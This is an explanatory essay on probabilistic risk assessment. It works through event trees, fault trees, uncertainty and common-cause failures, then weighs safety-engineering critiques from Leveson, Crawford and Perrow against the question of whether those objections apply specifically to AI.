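# Are the Objections to Probabilistic Risk Assessment Specific to AI?

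## How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause harm and how bad the harm will be. An analyst lists the accidents that could happen, breaks each one into steps, multiplies the probabilities of the steps, and pairs the result with the damage the accident would cause. Some industries call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) or quantitative risk assessment (QRA).

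Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) developed in the nuclear power industry, where it is still most established. Its first comprehensive use was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites an international survey in which every operating nuclear plant in the participating countries had at least a basic PRA. NASA (2016) lists aerospace, transport, chemicals and medicine as other fields that use the method, and Cross and Youngblood (2017) drafted a version for oil and gas rigs in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*.

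Critics in safety engineering have argued for decades that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks down for systems made of machines, software, people and organisations. Much the same objections now come up when people propose using PRA on AI. If the objections apply only to AI, nuclear regulators can carry on using PRA and AI developers need some other tool. If they apply to any complex system with people in it, they apply to a reactor control room as much as to a language model, and anyone who accepts PRA for the reactor needs a reason for rejecting it for the model.

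### Three questions and a table

The field's standard definition of risk comes from two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They boil a risk analysis down to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each accident the analyst thinks of gets one row in a table, with a description of the scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk is the whole table:

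R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

This rules out the common practice of defining risk as probability times consequence. Suppose one scenario kills one person every ten years on average, and another kills ten thousand people every hundred thousand years. Both products come to 0.1 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would treat the two as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer "probability and consequence", without multiplying them. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average loss is not enough for a decision-maker who cares more about the extremes than about the average.

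The product is still used to define risk. Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of training slides written for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, defines it this way, and Siu and colleagues concede that the definition is common among PRA specialists too, since a single number is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

An analyst can get more detail by sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst row. The running totals give the chance of at least one death, at least ten, at least a thousand, and so on. These chances form a falling curve when plotted against the number of deaths.

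The table may leave out scenarios that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick address this by adding row N + 1, "other", which holds every scenario missing from the list, and by asking what probability the evidence supports for it. The extra row makes the table logically complete, but it is much harder to say whether anyone can estimate its probability sensibly.

### A small example: losing the cooling

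A hypothetical industrial plant needs constant cooling. It loses its normal cooling once in 100 years on average, a frequency of 10⁻² a year. It has two backup pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on demand with probability 10⁻³ (one time in a thousand). If both fail, an operator can try to restore cooling by hand, but fails with probability 10⁻¹ (one time in ten). How often does the plant suffer damage?

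An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event, here the loss of normal cooling, and branches on whether each safeguard works. If at least one of the two pumps starts, the sequence ends safely. Otherwise, the tree branches again on whether the operator restores cooling before the plant overheats. The tree therefore has three endings, which fill three rows of the table.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Consequence |
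|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling fails; at least one pump works | almost 10⁻² | Brief interruption |
| Normal cooling fails; both pumps fail; operator recovers | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | Near miss |
| Normal cooling fails; both pumps fail; operator does not recover | 10⁻⁹ | Damage |

The probability of "both pumps fail" on the first branch comes from a fault tree, which works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. "Both pumps fail" goes at the top. Below it is an AND gate, because both "pump A fails" and "pump B fails" must happen to cause the top event. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities below it, giving 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If the plant needed both pumps running, the gate would be an OR gate, because either failure would be enough. An OR gate adds the probabilities (approximately, when they are small), so the answer would be 2 × 10⁻³, which is two thousand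 times higher.

Multiplying along the worst path through the event tree then gives

10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁹ a year,

or one damaging accident per billion years.

Every multiplication in this example assumes that the failures are independent. As Paté-Cornell states it, the general rule is that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*. The example uses the probability of B alone. It therefore assumes that pump B is as reliable just after pump A has failed as on any other day, that the operator is no more flustered by two failed pumps than by one, and that whatever disabled the normal cooling did not affect the pumps. Much of the case against PRA concerns how often real failures are not independent.

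A real assessment uses the same method on a much larger scale. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a short public explainer, each branch of the event tree stands for a plant system that has to respond, and each system has its own fault tree. The analyst estimates the frequency of every path that ends with a damaged reactor core and adds them up. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year. A Level 1 PRA stops there. Level 2 also estimates how much radioactive material escapes the plant, and Level 3 adds injuries and contaminated land. Siu and colleagues collected estimates of core damage frequency for 61 US reactors, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year. The accident in the example is a single path, and its frequency is at least four thousand times lower than any of those totals.

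The diagrams also show which failures contribute most to the total probability. Siriwardana analyzes a small fluid system with a tank, a pump and several valves, and lists its cut sets, the combinations of failures that are just enough to bring it down. There are eight, four of them pairs of valves, and together they give a failure probability of 1.61 × 10⁻⁵. The single pump accounts for 10⁻⁵ of that. An engineer who could afford only one improvement would therefore choose the pump, even if every number were off by the same factor.

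A failure rate of 10⁻² a year means an average of one failure per century, but the failures are not evenly spaced. If they occur at random at that average rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a one in three chance of at least one. Similarly, the accident ranked most likely may not be the next to happen. Siu and colleagues compare this to rolling two dice, where seven is the most likely total but comes up only one time in six.

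### Where the numbers come from

The best source for a failure probability is a long operating record. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled such records for the NRC's risk models in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*. Between 2006 and 2020, the 1,311 standby motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants were called on to start 410,593 times and failed 227 times, or about 5.5 times in ten thousand. A pump can also fail after it starts, with a probability of roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵ in the first hour and 8 × 10⁻⁶ in each later hour, according to the same tables. For a 24-hour job, the total is close to 9 × 10⁻⁴, so the example's 10⁻³ is a fair round number for a real pump.

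Data like these come largely from scheduled tests, and pumps may not work as well in an emergency. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) compared the estimates with how pumps performed when US plants needed them unexpectedly. The failures fell within the expected range.

Some components have never failed. Ma and colleagues found no case of a check valve (a one-way valve) failing to open in 44,791 demands. Zero is plainly the wrong estimate, so they use a standard statistical convention that amounts to counting half a failure, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about a thousand.

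An analyst usually has several kinds of evidence. Kaplan and Garrick sort it into general engineering knowledge, experience with similar equipment elsewhere, and the plant's own history, and combine them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose one plant's pumps have failed twice in 1,000 starts. That record alone suggests a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻³, but two failures are little evidence. The industry-wide distribution for standby pumps carries about as much weight as two failures in 3,500 starts. Pooling the two gives an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the industry average but well below the estimate from the plant's record alone. As the plant gathers more history, its own record gets more weight.

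A new design has no operating history, so analysts borrow data from similar systems. Paté-Cornell notes that the people who assessed the first nuclear power plants used data from reactors in US Navy submarines. Borrowed data deserve less trust, and Siriwardana presents a NASA rule of thumb that reflects this by giving each source an "error factor", roughly the ratio of a pessimistic value (the 95th percentile) to the median. Data on the same component get a factor of 3 if they come from another launch vehicle and 6 if they come from another industry. An engineer's undocumented judgment gets 15.

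Sometimes analysts have only expert judgment to go on. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists, and Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial". Some experts do not know the limits of their own knowledge, and some skew their answers towards the decision they want. She recommends asking experts only about the parts of a problem where they have real experience, consulting several of them, and where possible bringing them together to compare the reasoning behind their estimates.

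In the cooling example, the analyst has to use judgment to estimate how likely the operator is to fail. If two pumps fail together only once in a million demands, almost no one has seen an operator respond to it. The analyst can run simulator exercises or reason from other tasks done under stress, but cannot count actual cases. The final 10⁻⁹ therefore doesn't show that one of its factors is based on hundreds of thousands of pump starts, while another may be based only on expert judgment.

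### Why the answer should be a range

Probabilistic risk assessment involves both aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. If a die is known to be fair, the uncertainty about the next roll is only aleatory. Each face has a probability of one in six, and further study won't improve on that. If the die might be loaded, the probabilities themselves are also uncertain. That uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred rolls would reduce it.

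Likewise, uncertainty about whether a pump will start the next time somebody presses the button is aleatory, while uncertainty about its underlying failure rate is epistemic. Siu and colleagues add that the line between the two is a modelling decision. For example, an analyst who treats every pump failure as random has chosen to leave causes such as worn bearings out of the model.

Kaplan and Garrick build the distinction into their definition. They use "frequency" for how often something would happen over very many repetitions, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst does not know the true frequency of an accident, so the second entry in each row should be a probability distribution over possible frequencies. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence.

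The pump data show why a single figure would mislead. Ma and colleagues give a mean failure-to-start probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. With 227 failures on record, chance variation in the count would leave the average uncertain by only about 10 per cent either way. The range is far wider because it covers real differences between plants, and someone assessing a particular plant does not know in advance whether its pumps are among the more reliable ones.

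Suppose the round numbers in the cooling example are middle estimates, with an error factor of 3 for the loss-of-cooling frequency and the pump failure rate, and 5 for the operator's number. Both pumps are the same model, so any error in the failure rate applies to both. In a large assessment, software draws a random value for every input, computes the answer, and repeats this several thousand times. Here, if the inputs follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a pocket calculator is enough. The 90 per cent range for the accident is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, so fairly modest uncertainty in three inputs produces a range whose top is about 350 times its bottom.

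The mean of that distribution is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the original answer, because the high values raise the mean much more than the low ones lower it. The NRC compares the mean with its numerical guidelines, so an analyst who multiplies middle estimates and reports 10⁻⁹ has understated the figure the regulator uses, even though none of the inputs is wrong.

All of this covers uncertainty about the inputs, and only that. The range takes it for granted that the tree has the right branches.

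### What the example leaves out

The cooling example contains two pumps and one operator. A real plant is a sociotechnical system, meaning that its behaviour depends on its technology, the people who run it, the organisations around them and how all of these interact. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adopts a textbook list of what distinguishes such systems. Their parts depend on one another, they have many feedback loops, they behave in ways nobody could find by studying the parts separately, small disturbances can have large effects, and they adapt. For instance, a reliable alarm can make the operators who rely on it less attentive, even though the alarm has no fault and the operators were attentive before.

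Maintenance is the easiest omission to fix. Ma gives the average share of time that a motor-driven pump is out of service for testing or maintenance as 6.6 × 10⁻³, which makes a pump about eleven times more likely to be out of service than to fail to start. Even if the plant never services both pumps at once, the backup can now fail in a new way, with one pump out for maintenance and the other failing on demand. This raises the probability of having no pump from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and makes the accident about fourteen times as frequent. The NRC's models routinely include such outages.

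Budgets, training and regulation are harder to represent in an event tree. Managers decide how often to overhaul the pumps, how many technicians to keep, and whether operators practise the manual recovery every month or only read about it once a year. An inspector may or may not notice when the practice stops. None of these factors has its own branch in the tree, but they change the probabilities on the existing branches, and one year of tight budgets can worsen several of those probabilities together.

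Flehmig and colleagues reviewed risk standards, textbooks and recent proposals for AI, and found no mathematical expression of risk with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisations interact. They focus on AI, and their test case is a system that warns control-room staff of spreading gas while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. But the formula they start from, and find inadequate, is Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets from 1981. If that formula lacks a necessary term, it has always lacked it for reactors too.

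A missing symbol is fairly weak evidence, though. The triplet definition doesn't limit what counts as a scenario, so a row in the table could read "management cuts the training budget, and two years later an operator opens the wrong valve." Siu and colleagues also say that PRA can include any systematic engineering analysis that answers the three questions, with or without event trees and fault trees. The harder problem is filling in the second column, the scenario's likelihood. An analyst who needs a failure rate for a pump can look up a record of 410,593 attempted pump starts, but nobody has kept a comparable record of budget decisions.

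## The case against probabilistic risk assessment in complex systems

An analyst with no record of budget decisions can leave them out of the tree or guess at their effect. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of PRA, objects to both. Her case fills only about four pages of *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), but it covers most of what critics in her field have said. Jack Crawford, a retired British Army colonel who reviewed the safety of weapons, raised similar doubts in *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (Crawford, 2001). The sociologist Charles Perrow reached similar conclusions earlier, through a different argument, in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984.

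### Failures with a shared cause

In the cooling example, the analyst multiplied 10⁻³ by 10⁻³ and estimated that both pumps would fail together once in a million demands. Leveson's main objection is to that multiplication. Most accidents in well-designed systems involve two or more unlikely events at once. People multiply the probabilities as if the events were independent and get a tiny number, but the events often share a cause that the tree leaves out.

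Suppose the plant's owner neglects maintenance, and there is a one in a hundred chance that this neglect has disabled both pumps by the time the normal cooling fails. The frequency of damage is then

10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵ a year,

or one accident per hundred thousand years instead of one per billion. That is ten thousand times the independent result. Part of the increase comes simply from having worse pumps, since each one now fails at least one time in a hundred. But two independent pumps that bad would still give only about 10⁻⁷ a year. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from the pumps failing together.

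The one in a hundred is invented, but a much smaller number would have a similar effect. Any shared cause more likely than one in a million will dominate the answer. Adding a third pump of the same kind would make the original figure a thousand times smaller but would not address the neglect.

Neglect would probably affect more than the pumps. If it also makes the normal cooling fail once in ten years and leaves the operators so out of practice that they fail half the time, the accident frequency becomes 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This is one accident per 2,000 years, even though the tree has the same branches as before.

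Leveson's real example is the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical, and the reaction released about 40 tons of MIC into the air over a populated area. By conservative estimates, 2,000 people died and 200,000 were injured. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the MIC cold, instruments to warn of trouble, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it and a water curtain to knock it down. Leveson counts all five as out of operation that night. If each had been out of operation a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all five being out together would have been one in 100,000.

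Their problems were far from independent. Demand for MIC had dropped after 1981, and Union Carbide was pressing the plant to reduce its losses. Managers cut the maintenance and operating staff in half. They also switched off the refrigeration to save money, although the operating manual required it whenever the system contained MIC. The tank then sat at nearly 20°C instead of 5°C, so managers raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match, and staff stopped logging the temperature. On the night of the leak, a worker was washing out pipes near the tank. The job of the supervisor who should have overseen him no longer existed, and the person who should have inserted a disk to seal off the pipe had not turned up for his shift.

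Leveson says that a PRA "most likely" would have treated these conditions as independent and dismissed the combination as too remote to consider. That is a conjecture, since she doesn't cite an actual assessment of the plant. Analysts also routinely account for common-cause failure, the failure of several components for one shared reason, by adding a factor for the share of failures that affect every copy at once. Crawford calls these "fudge factors" that at least move the numbers in the right direction, while Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), in *From Our Readers*, reply that the factors come from records of real joint failures. But such factors usually apply to sets of similar components, like two pumps of the same model, so they wouldn't usually cover a refrigerator, a flare tower and a temperature alarm, which share little besides an owner.

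### Where the tree begins

Leveson argues that the choice of initiating event in an event tree is arbitrary, because an analyst could always add an earlier one. The Indian government traced the Bhopal disaster to a badly cleaned pipe, while Union Carbide's lawyers traced it to sabotage. Another analyst could start with the decision to abolish a supervisor's job, or with the fall in demand for methyl isocyanate.

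An arbitrary starting point doesn't make the calculation wrong if earlier events affect only the first step. The historical frequency of cooling losses, for example, already includes losses due to poor maintenance. Errors arise when an earlier event also affects later branches or several starting points. Leveson quotes an analysis of an offshore oil platform that treats failures of the foundation, the jacket (the frame that holds the platform up) and the deck as mutually exclusive ways for an accident to begin. But a builder under pressure to save money might use poor materials in all three, and then a single wave could break them together. A tree that starts with the broken foundation omits the budget pressure that also weakened the jacket and deck. So this objection mostly explains how an analysis can miss shared causes.

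The starting point also affects what people repair. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed the plane. Government investigators and the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. Less than two years later, the same failure brought down a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. This example concerns an accident investigation, so it isn't direct evidence against PRA, but a PRA analyst also has to decide how far back to trace the causes, and has the same reasons to stop at a convenient point.

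### Design errors and the relief valve

Leveson's most telling example is an Air Force system with a relief valve that an operator could open to prevent a dangerous build-up of pressure, and a second valve in case the first one failed. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve, and the indicator lights showed it as open, but it was still shut. The designers had wired the lights to detect power at the valve rather than the valve's position, so the lights confirmed only that somebody had pressed the button. The operator saw no reason to open the second valve, and there was an explosion.

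An extensive PRA of this system had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together. But nobody had put the wiring mistake in the tree, and the backup helps only if the operator knows that the first valve has stuck. With misleading lights, the system fails whenever the first valve does. If each valve sticks one time in a thousand, the system fails a thousand times as often as it would if both valves had to stick together. Leveson adds that the reactor at Three Mile Island had the same type of flaw, with an indicator showing that the control system had ordered a valve to close when the valve had stuck open.

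She thinks the worst effect of PRA is the overconfidence it creates. An engineer who has read that a double valve failure is a one-in-a-million event has less reason to check the wiring.

In principle, the analysts could have included the wiring by adding a branch for "operator doesn't realise the valve is shut". But somebody would first have had to notice the flaw, and then it would make more sense to rewire the light. Leveson generalises this to all such flaws, arguing that if engineers knew enough to measure them, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them."

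This is convincing for a cheap wiring change, but less so for a flaw that is expensive to remove or is one of thousands. A paper Leveson co-wrote, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), contains a counterexample. The Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers to let it fly with problems that were not fully resolved. The paper calls deciding which of them to tackle first "a difficult problem in itself". NASA couldn't fix everything at once, so it had to rank the problems, which requires at least a rough measurement.

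One valve did fail in the Air Force accident, but in a component interaction accident every component does what its designers intended, and the harm comes from how the components interact. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it up with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. High liquid levels then triggered an automatic system that closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief devices had worked as designed, so even accurate failure rates for valves and sensors would not have revealed the problem. Crawford gives another example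 from his own work, a proposed anti-tank mine that in some conditions would have killed soldiers who were laying it exactly as the drill required.

To gauge how much of the total risk comes from accidents like these, Crawford looked for the opposite kind, accidents caused by chance hardware failures, which PRA handles best. He found very few. A booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive described 34 control system failures and attributed none to random hardware failure. At a Ministry of Defence meeting, a dozen specialists could think of only one accident caused by a combination of random events. These samples are small and weren't chosen to be representative. Crawford also allows that PRA may be part of the reason chance failures cause so few accidents, since it may have led engineers to guard against them well.

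### Management and safety culture

Some of the causes at Bhopal were decisions about staffing and spending, and Leveson says there is no effective way to include such decisions in a PRA. Analysts either leave them out, because they don't know how to get a failure probability for a safety culture, or make up a number.

In the 1970s, a researcher named Johnson tried to build management into fault trees with a method called the Management Oversight Risk Tree (MORT). According to Leveson, he ended up with a checklist of several hundred questions. One is whether top executives had shown concern for safety through "vigorous, visible personal action". An auditor might find that question useful, but if the answer is no, the checklist gives an analyst no way to decide whether to raise the pump failure rate by 10 per cent or multiply it by ten.

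The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, shows how a company's priorities can undermine a safeguard. The assistant boatswain was supposed to close the doors to the car deck, and the first officer was supposed to check that he had. On paper, this check provides the same redundancy as a backup pump. But the assistant boatswain didn't close the doors, and the first officer had already left the car deck to keep to the schedule. Leveson traces his hurry to the owners, who needed fast turnarounds to compete and pressed their officers to sail on time. Crawford cites the judge in the case, who criticised a "disease of sloppiness" that had spread from the top of the company. An analyst might have estimated how often an officer skips a check, but it is much harder to estimate how that rate changes when management starts to worry about the timetable.

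PRA specialists reply that a plant's own failure data already reflect how its managers have run it. This holds only while the managers keep running it the same way. When the Bhopal plant was new, its operators and technicians had the equivalent of two years of college chemistry or chemical engineering, plus six months of training from Union Carbide. As the plant lost money, many skilled workers left and were replaced by unskilled workers or not at all. Failure rates from the early years would have been a poor guide to the risk of an accident in December 1984.

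### Old data in new conditions

That point is central to Crawford's case. He had worked on weapons safety in Britain and Australia for 17 years, and the probabilities he saw there had made him suspicious. One team put the chance of a mine's fuze going off early at 1 in 10⁴⁴. Testing a billion fuzes every second since the Big Bang would give fewer than 10²⁷ trials.

In another case, the designers of a weapon chose an electromechanical device that had an excellent record in a different application. After pages of calculations about the stresses it would face in the weapon, they predicted 9.116 mechanical failures per billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failed within the first hour of total operating time. That is roughly 200 million times the predicted rate, although two failures are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The two devices failed in different ways, neither of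 which the designers had considered.

Crawford's explanation comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Past results depend on the conditions that produced them, and nobody can recreate those conditions exactly or even be sure of having recorded them all. No purely mathematical method can therefore carry a failure rate over to new conditions, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether they are similar enough to the old ones. Deming thought prediction was possible only for a stable system, one whose performance varies within a steady range. Maintaining stability takes constant work, and moving a component into a new machine destroys that stability. Crawford had yet to find a reliability database with any assurance that its figures came from stable systems.

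The Moerdijk explosion fits this account well. Tests had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, so everyone at the plant still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

Crawford's argument is strongest for new designs, where people most want a prediction, and weaker for mature equipment. The pump records from US nuclear plants cover one type of machine doing the same job for 15 years, and the failure rates held up in unplanned use. Crawford found one study that compared predicted and observed reliability, also for nuclear equipment, and it reported reasonably good agreement. He wasn't satisfied, partly because safety is harder to predict than reliability. Still, conditions can be stable enough to make an old failure rate useful.

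Crawford's second complaint is about figures like 9.116 failures per billion hours. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished between a definite prediction and an exact one. "This device is extremely unlikely to fail" is definite, because it commits the speaker to something that others can rely on. The numerical figure is also exact, but the extra digits give nobody more reason to rely on it, and they can't correct a mistaken underlying judgment. Crawford values an honest account of how an important number might be wrong more than the number itself.

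### Accidents that nobody could foresee

Leveson and Crawford mostly describe accidents that a better analysis might have caught, whereas Perrow argues that no analysis would be good enough for some systems.

He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow), four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

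Perrow blames two properties of the system. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, in which processes run fast, must happen in a fixed order and leave little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone has understood it. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage.

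| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A failing dam may be impossible to stop, but everyone understands what is happening. The parts of a university interact in unexpected ways, but if a teacher is absent, someone can usually find a substitute. When a system has both unexpected interactions and little room to recover, Perrow says, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that the designers could not have anticipated. He calls this a "normal" or "system" accident.

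One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat made it runnier, and then through the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned hoses on the fire, which only spread the oil. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated. The blasts came from three small, nominally empty gas cylinders that someone had stored just inside the door, but the firefighters thought the oil was still giving off explosive gas. An analyst could draw a tree for this accident now, but it is hard to imagine anyone drawing it beforehand, along with the thousands of other trees that would have seemed just as plausible.

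Perrow points out that each safeguard added as the usual remedy is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They accept Perrow's point about redundancy but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

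Perrow's theory implies that a PRA will always leave some accidents in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, but it doesn't help estimate their probability, so they could account for most of the risk or almost none of it. Perrow writes that "normal" describes a characteristic of the system and is "not a statement of frequency", and he expects such accidents to be rare.

Perrow's own examples suggest that unforeseeable interactions do not account for most of the risk. In his encyclopedia article, he says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also considers ordinary component failures vastly more common than system accidents. Bhopal is therefore good evidence for Leveson's shared causes but not for unforeseeable interactions.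 Perrow's categories are also hard to apply consistently. His chart places marine transport among the linear systems, while his encyclopedia article lists it among the complex and tightly coupled ones.

Fukushima raises the same difficulty. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, written three weeks after the tsunami, notes that the plant's engineers had expected waves of at most 10.5 feet, but the actual wave was between 30 and 46 feet. A former director of the plant said there had been no precedent to work from, which is the kind of reliance on the past that Crawford warned about. But Perrow also reports that a member of Japan's parliament raised the tsunami risk with the plant's owner at least 20 times in 2003. Later in 2011, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) described the disaster as unpredictable, but it seems fairer to say that people had predicted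 it and the owner had not acted.

### Seven premises and two conclusions

Without the examples, the critics' case comes down to seven premises:

1. One cause, such as a budget cut, can weaken several safeguards at once.
2. The analyst has to choose where an accident begins, and earlier causes then drop out of view.
3. A design can contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, so harm can occur even when every component works as intended.
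4. Management and safety culture change the probabilities, and nobody has a sound way to measure by how much.
5. If engineers understand a flaw well enough to measure it, they would do better to fix it.
6. Past failure rates are a guide to the future only while conditions stay stable.
7. In a complex and tightly coupled system, parts can interact in ways that nobody can list in advance.

None of these objections refers to AI. Their examples are chemical plants, ships, aircraft, reactors and weapons, and several predate the personal computer. Leveson's 2026 paper does say that AI will aggravate the problems of process control, but only in one sentence.

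Most of the evidence supports the conclusion that the numbers from a PRA are incomplete and tend to be too low, not the stronger conclusion that they mean nothing. Leaving out a scenario can only reduce the total, and ignoring a shared cause of failure makes the product of the failure probabilities too small. Some omissions instead make the estimate too high. Event trees rarely give credit for operators' improvisation, for example. Perrow describes how operators at Three Mile Island kept the coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days. Leveson herself notes that reports tend to record what operators did only when it made things worse.

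Leveson argues for the weaker conclusion but leans towards the strong one. In the book, she says that assuming independence leads to a large underestimate, and suggests only that there "may" be better ways than PRA to understand risk. Her 2026 paper is also mild in calling the assumptions behind the older tools "no longer complete", but it then defines risk without any failure probabilities. She is bluntest in a set of lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson), where she calls PRA results unreliable and says that every accident she has seen had a PRA showing it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who studies accidents doesn't see the plants that had a PRA and no accident, and a PRA that gives an accident a low probability doesn't rule it out.

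Perrow is closer to the weaker conclusion on the numbers, though he wants to abandon or completely redesign some of the systems. He asks people to "also consider" the worst case alongside the probabilities, even though he agrees with a colleague that the record of nuclear reactors is too small to be statistically meaningful, which sounds like the strong view.

Crawford states the strong conclusion most plainly. He writes that the numbers "do not represent the probabilities of future events", and that if nobody can justify the "P" in PRA, only the "P" should go. As a safety regulator, he had learned a lot by asking where the numbers came from, and he thought they were useful for comparing designs and finding weak points. He also thought that because PRA is biased towards optimism, a result that still shows too much risk is proof that the system needs improving. That last argument fits badly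 with his conclusion, because if the true risk is at least as high as the figure, then the figure gives a lower bound on the probability of future events.

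## The case for probabilistic risk assessment

Three PRA specialists, one of them at NASA headquarters, replied to Crawford's article within months. Vesely and colleagues concede that most failure databases don't guarantee stable conditions, that most PRAs model only some kinds of failure, and that nobody should take a PRA result at face value. But they regard these as faults in particular assessments, which a better analyst could correct, and they think none of the critics' seven premises invalidates the method itself.

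### Putting shared causes into the model

The first premise was that one cause can weaken several safeguards at once. The simplest version of the usual correction for common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each pump in the cooling example fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

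The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶. Both pumps therefore fail about once in ten thousand demands, and the frequency of damage becomes

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ a year,

or one accident per ten million years. That is a hundred times the independent result.

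The correction also changes the engineering advice. A third identical pump now makes almost no difference, because whatever disables the first two disables the third as well. The owner would do better to buy a different kind of pump, or to have a different crew maintain it.

Even a rough value of β is much better than none. If β is really 1 per cent instead of 10, the accident frequency is about 10⁻⁸ a year, which is still eleven times the figure for independent pumps. Vesely and colleagues add that when joint failures turn out to contribute a lot to the risk, analysts look for the specific causes and ways to protect against them.

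However, a beta factor can only reflect recorded cases of a shared cause disabling similar components. It is also an average over many plants, so it will be too low for a plant in decline. And it links the pumps only to each other. In the plant described earlier, where neglect also affected the normal cooling and the operators, the accident frequency was 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 5,000 times the beta-factor result.

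Paté-Cornell argues that describing risk in words instead of numbers makes things worse. An expert who calls one risk "small" and another "moderate" gives a manager no rational way to divide a budget between them. More importantly, she says, qualitative analysis generally doesn't account for dependence. Her example is the "perfect storm" off New England, where three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. Separate judgments that each storm was survivable would have missed the extra damage they did together.

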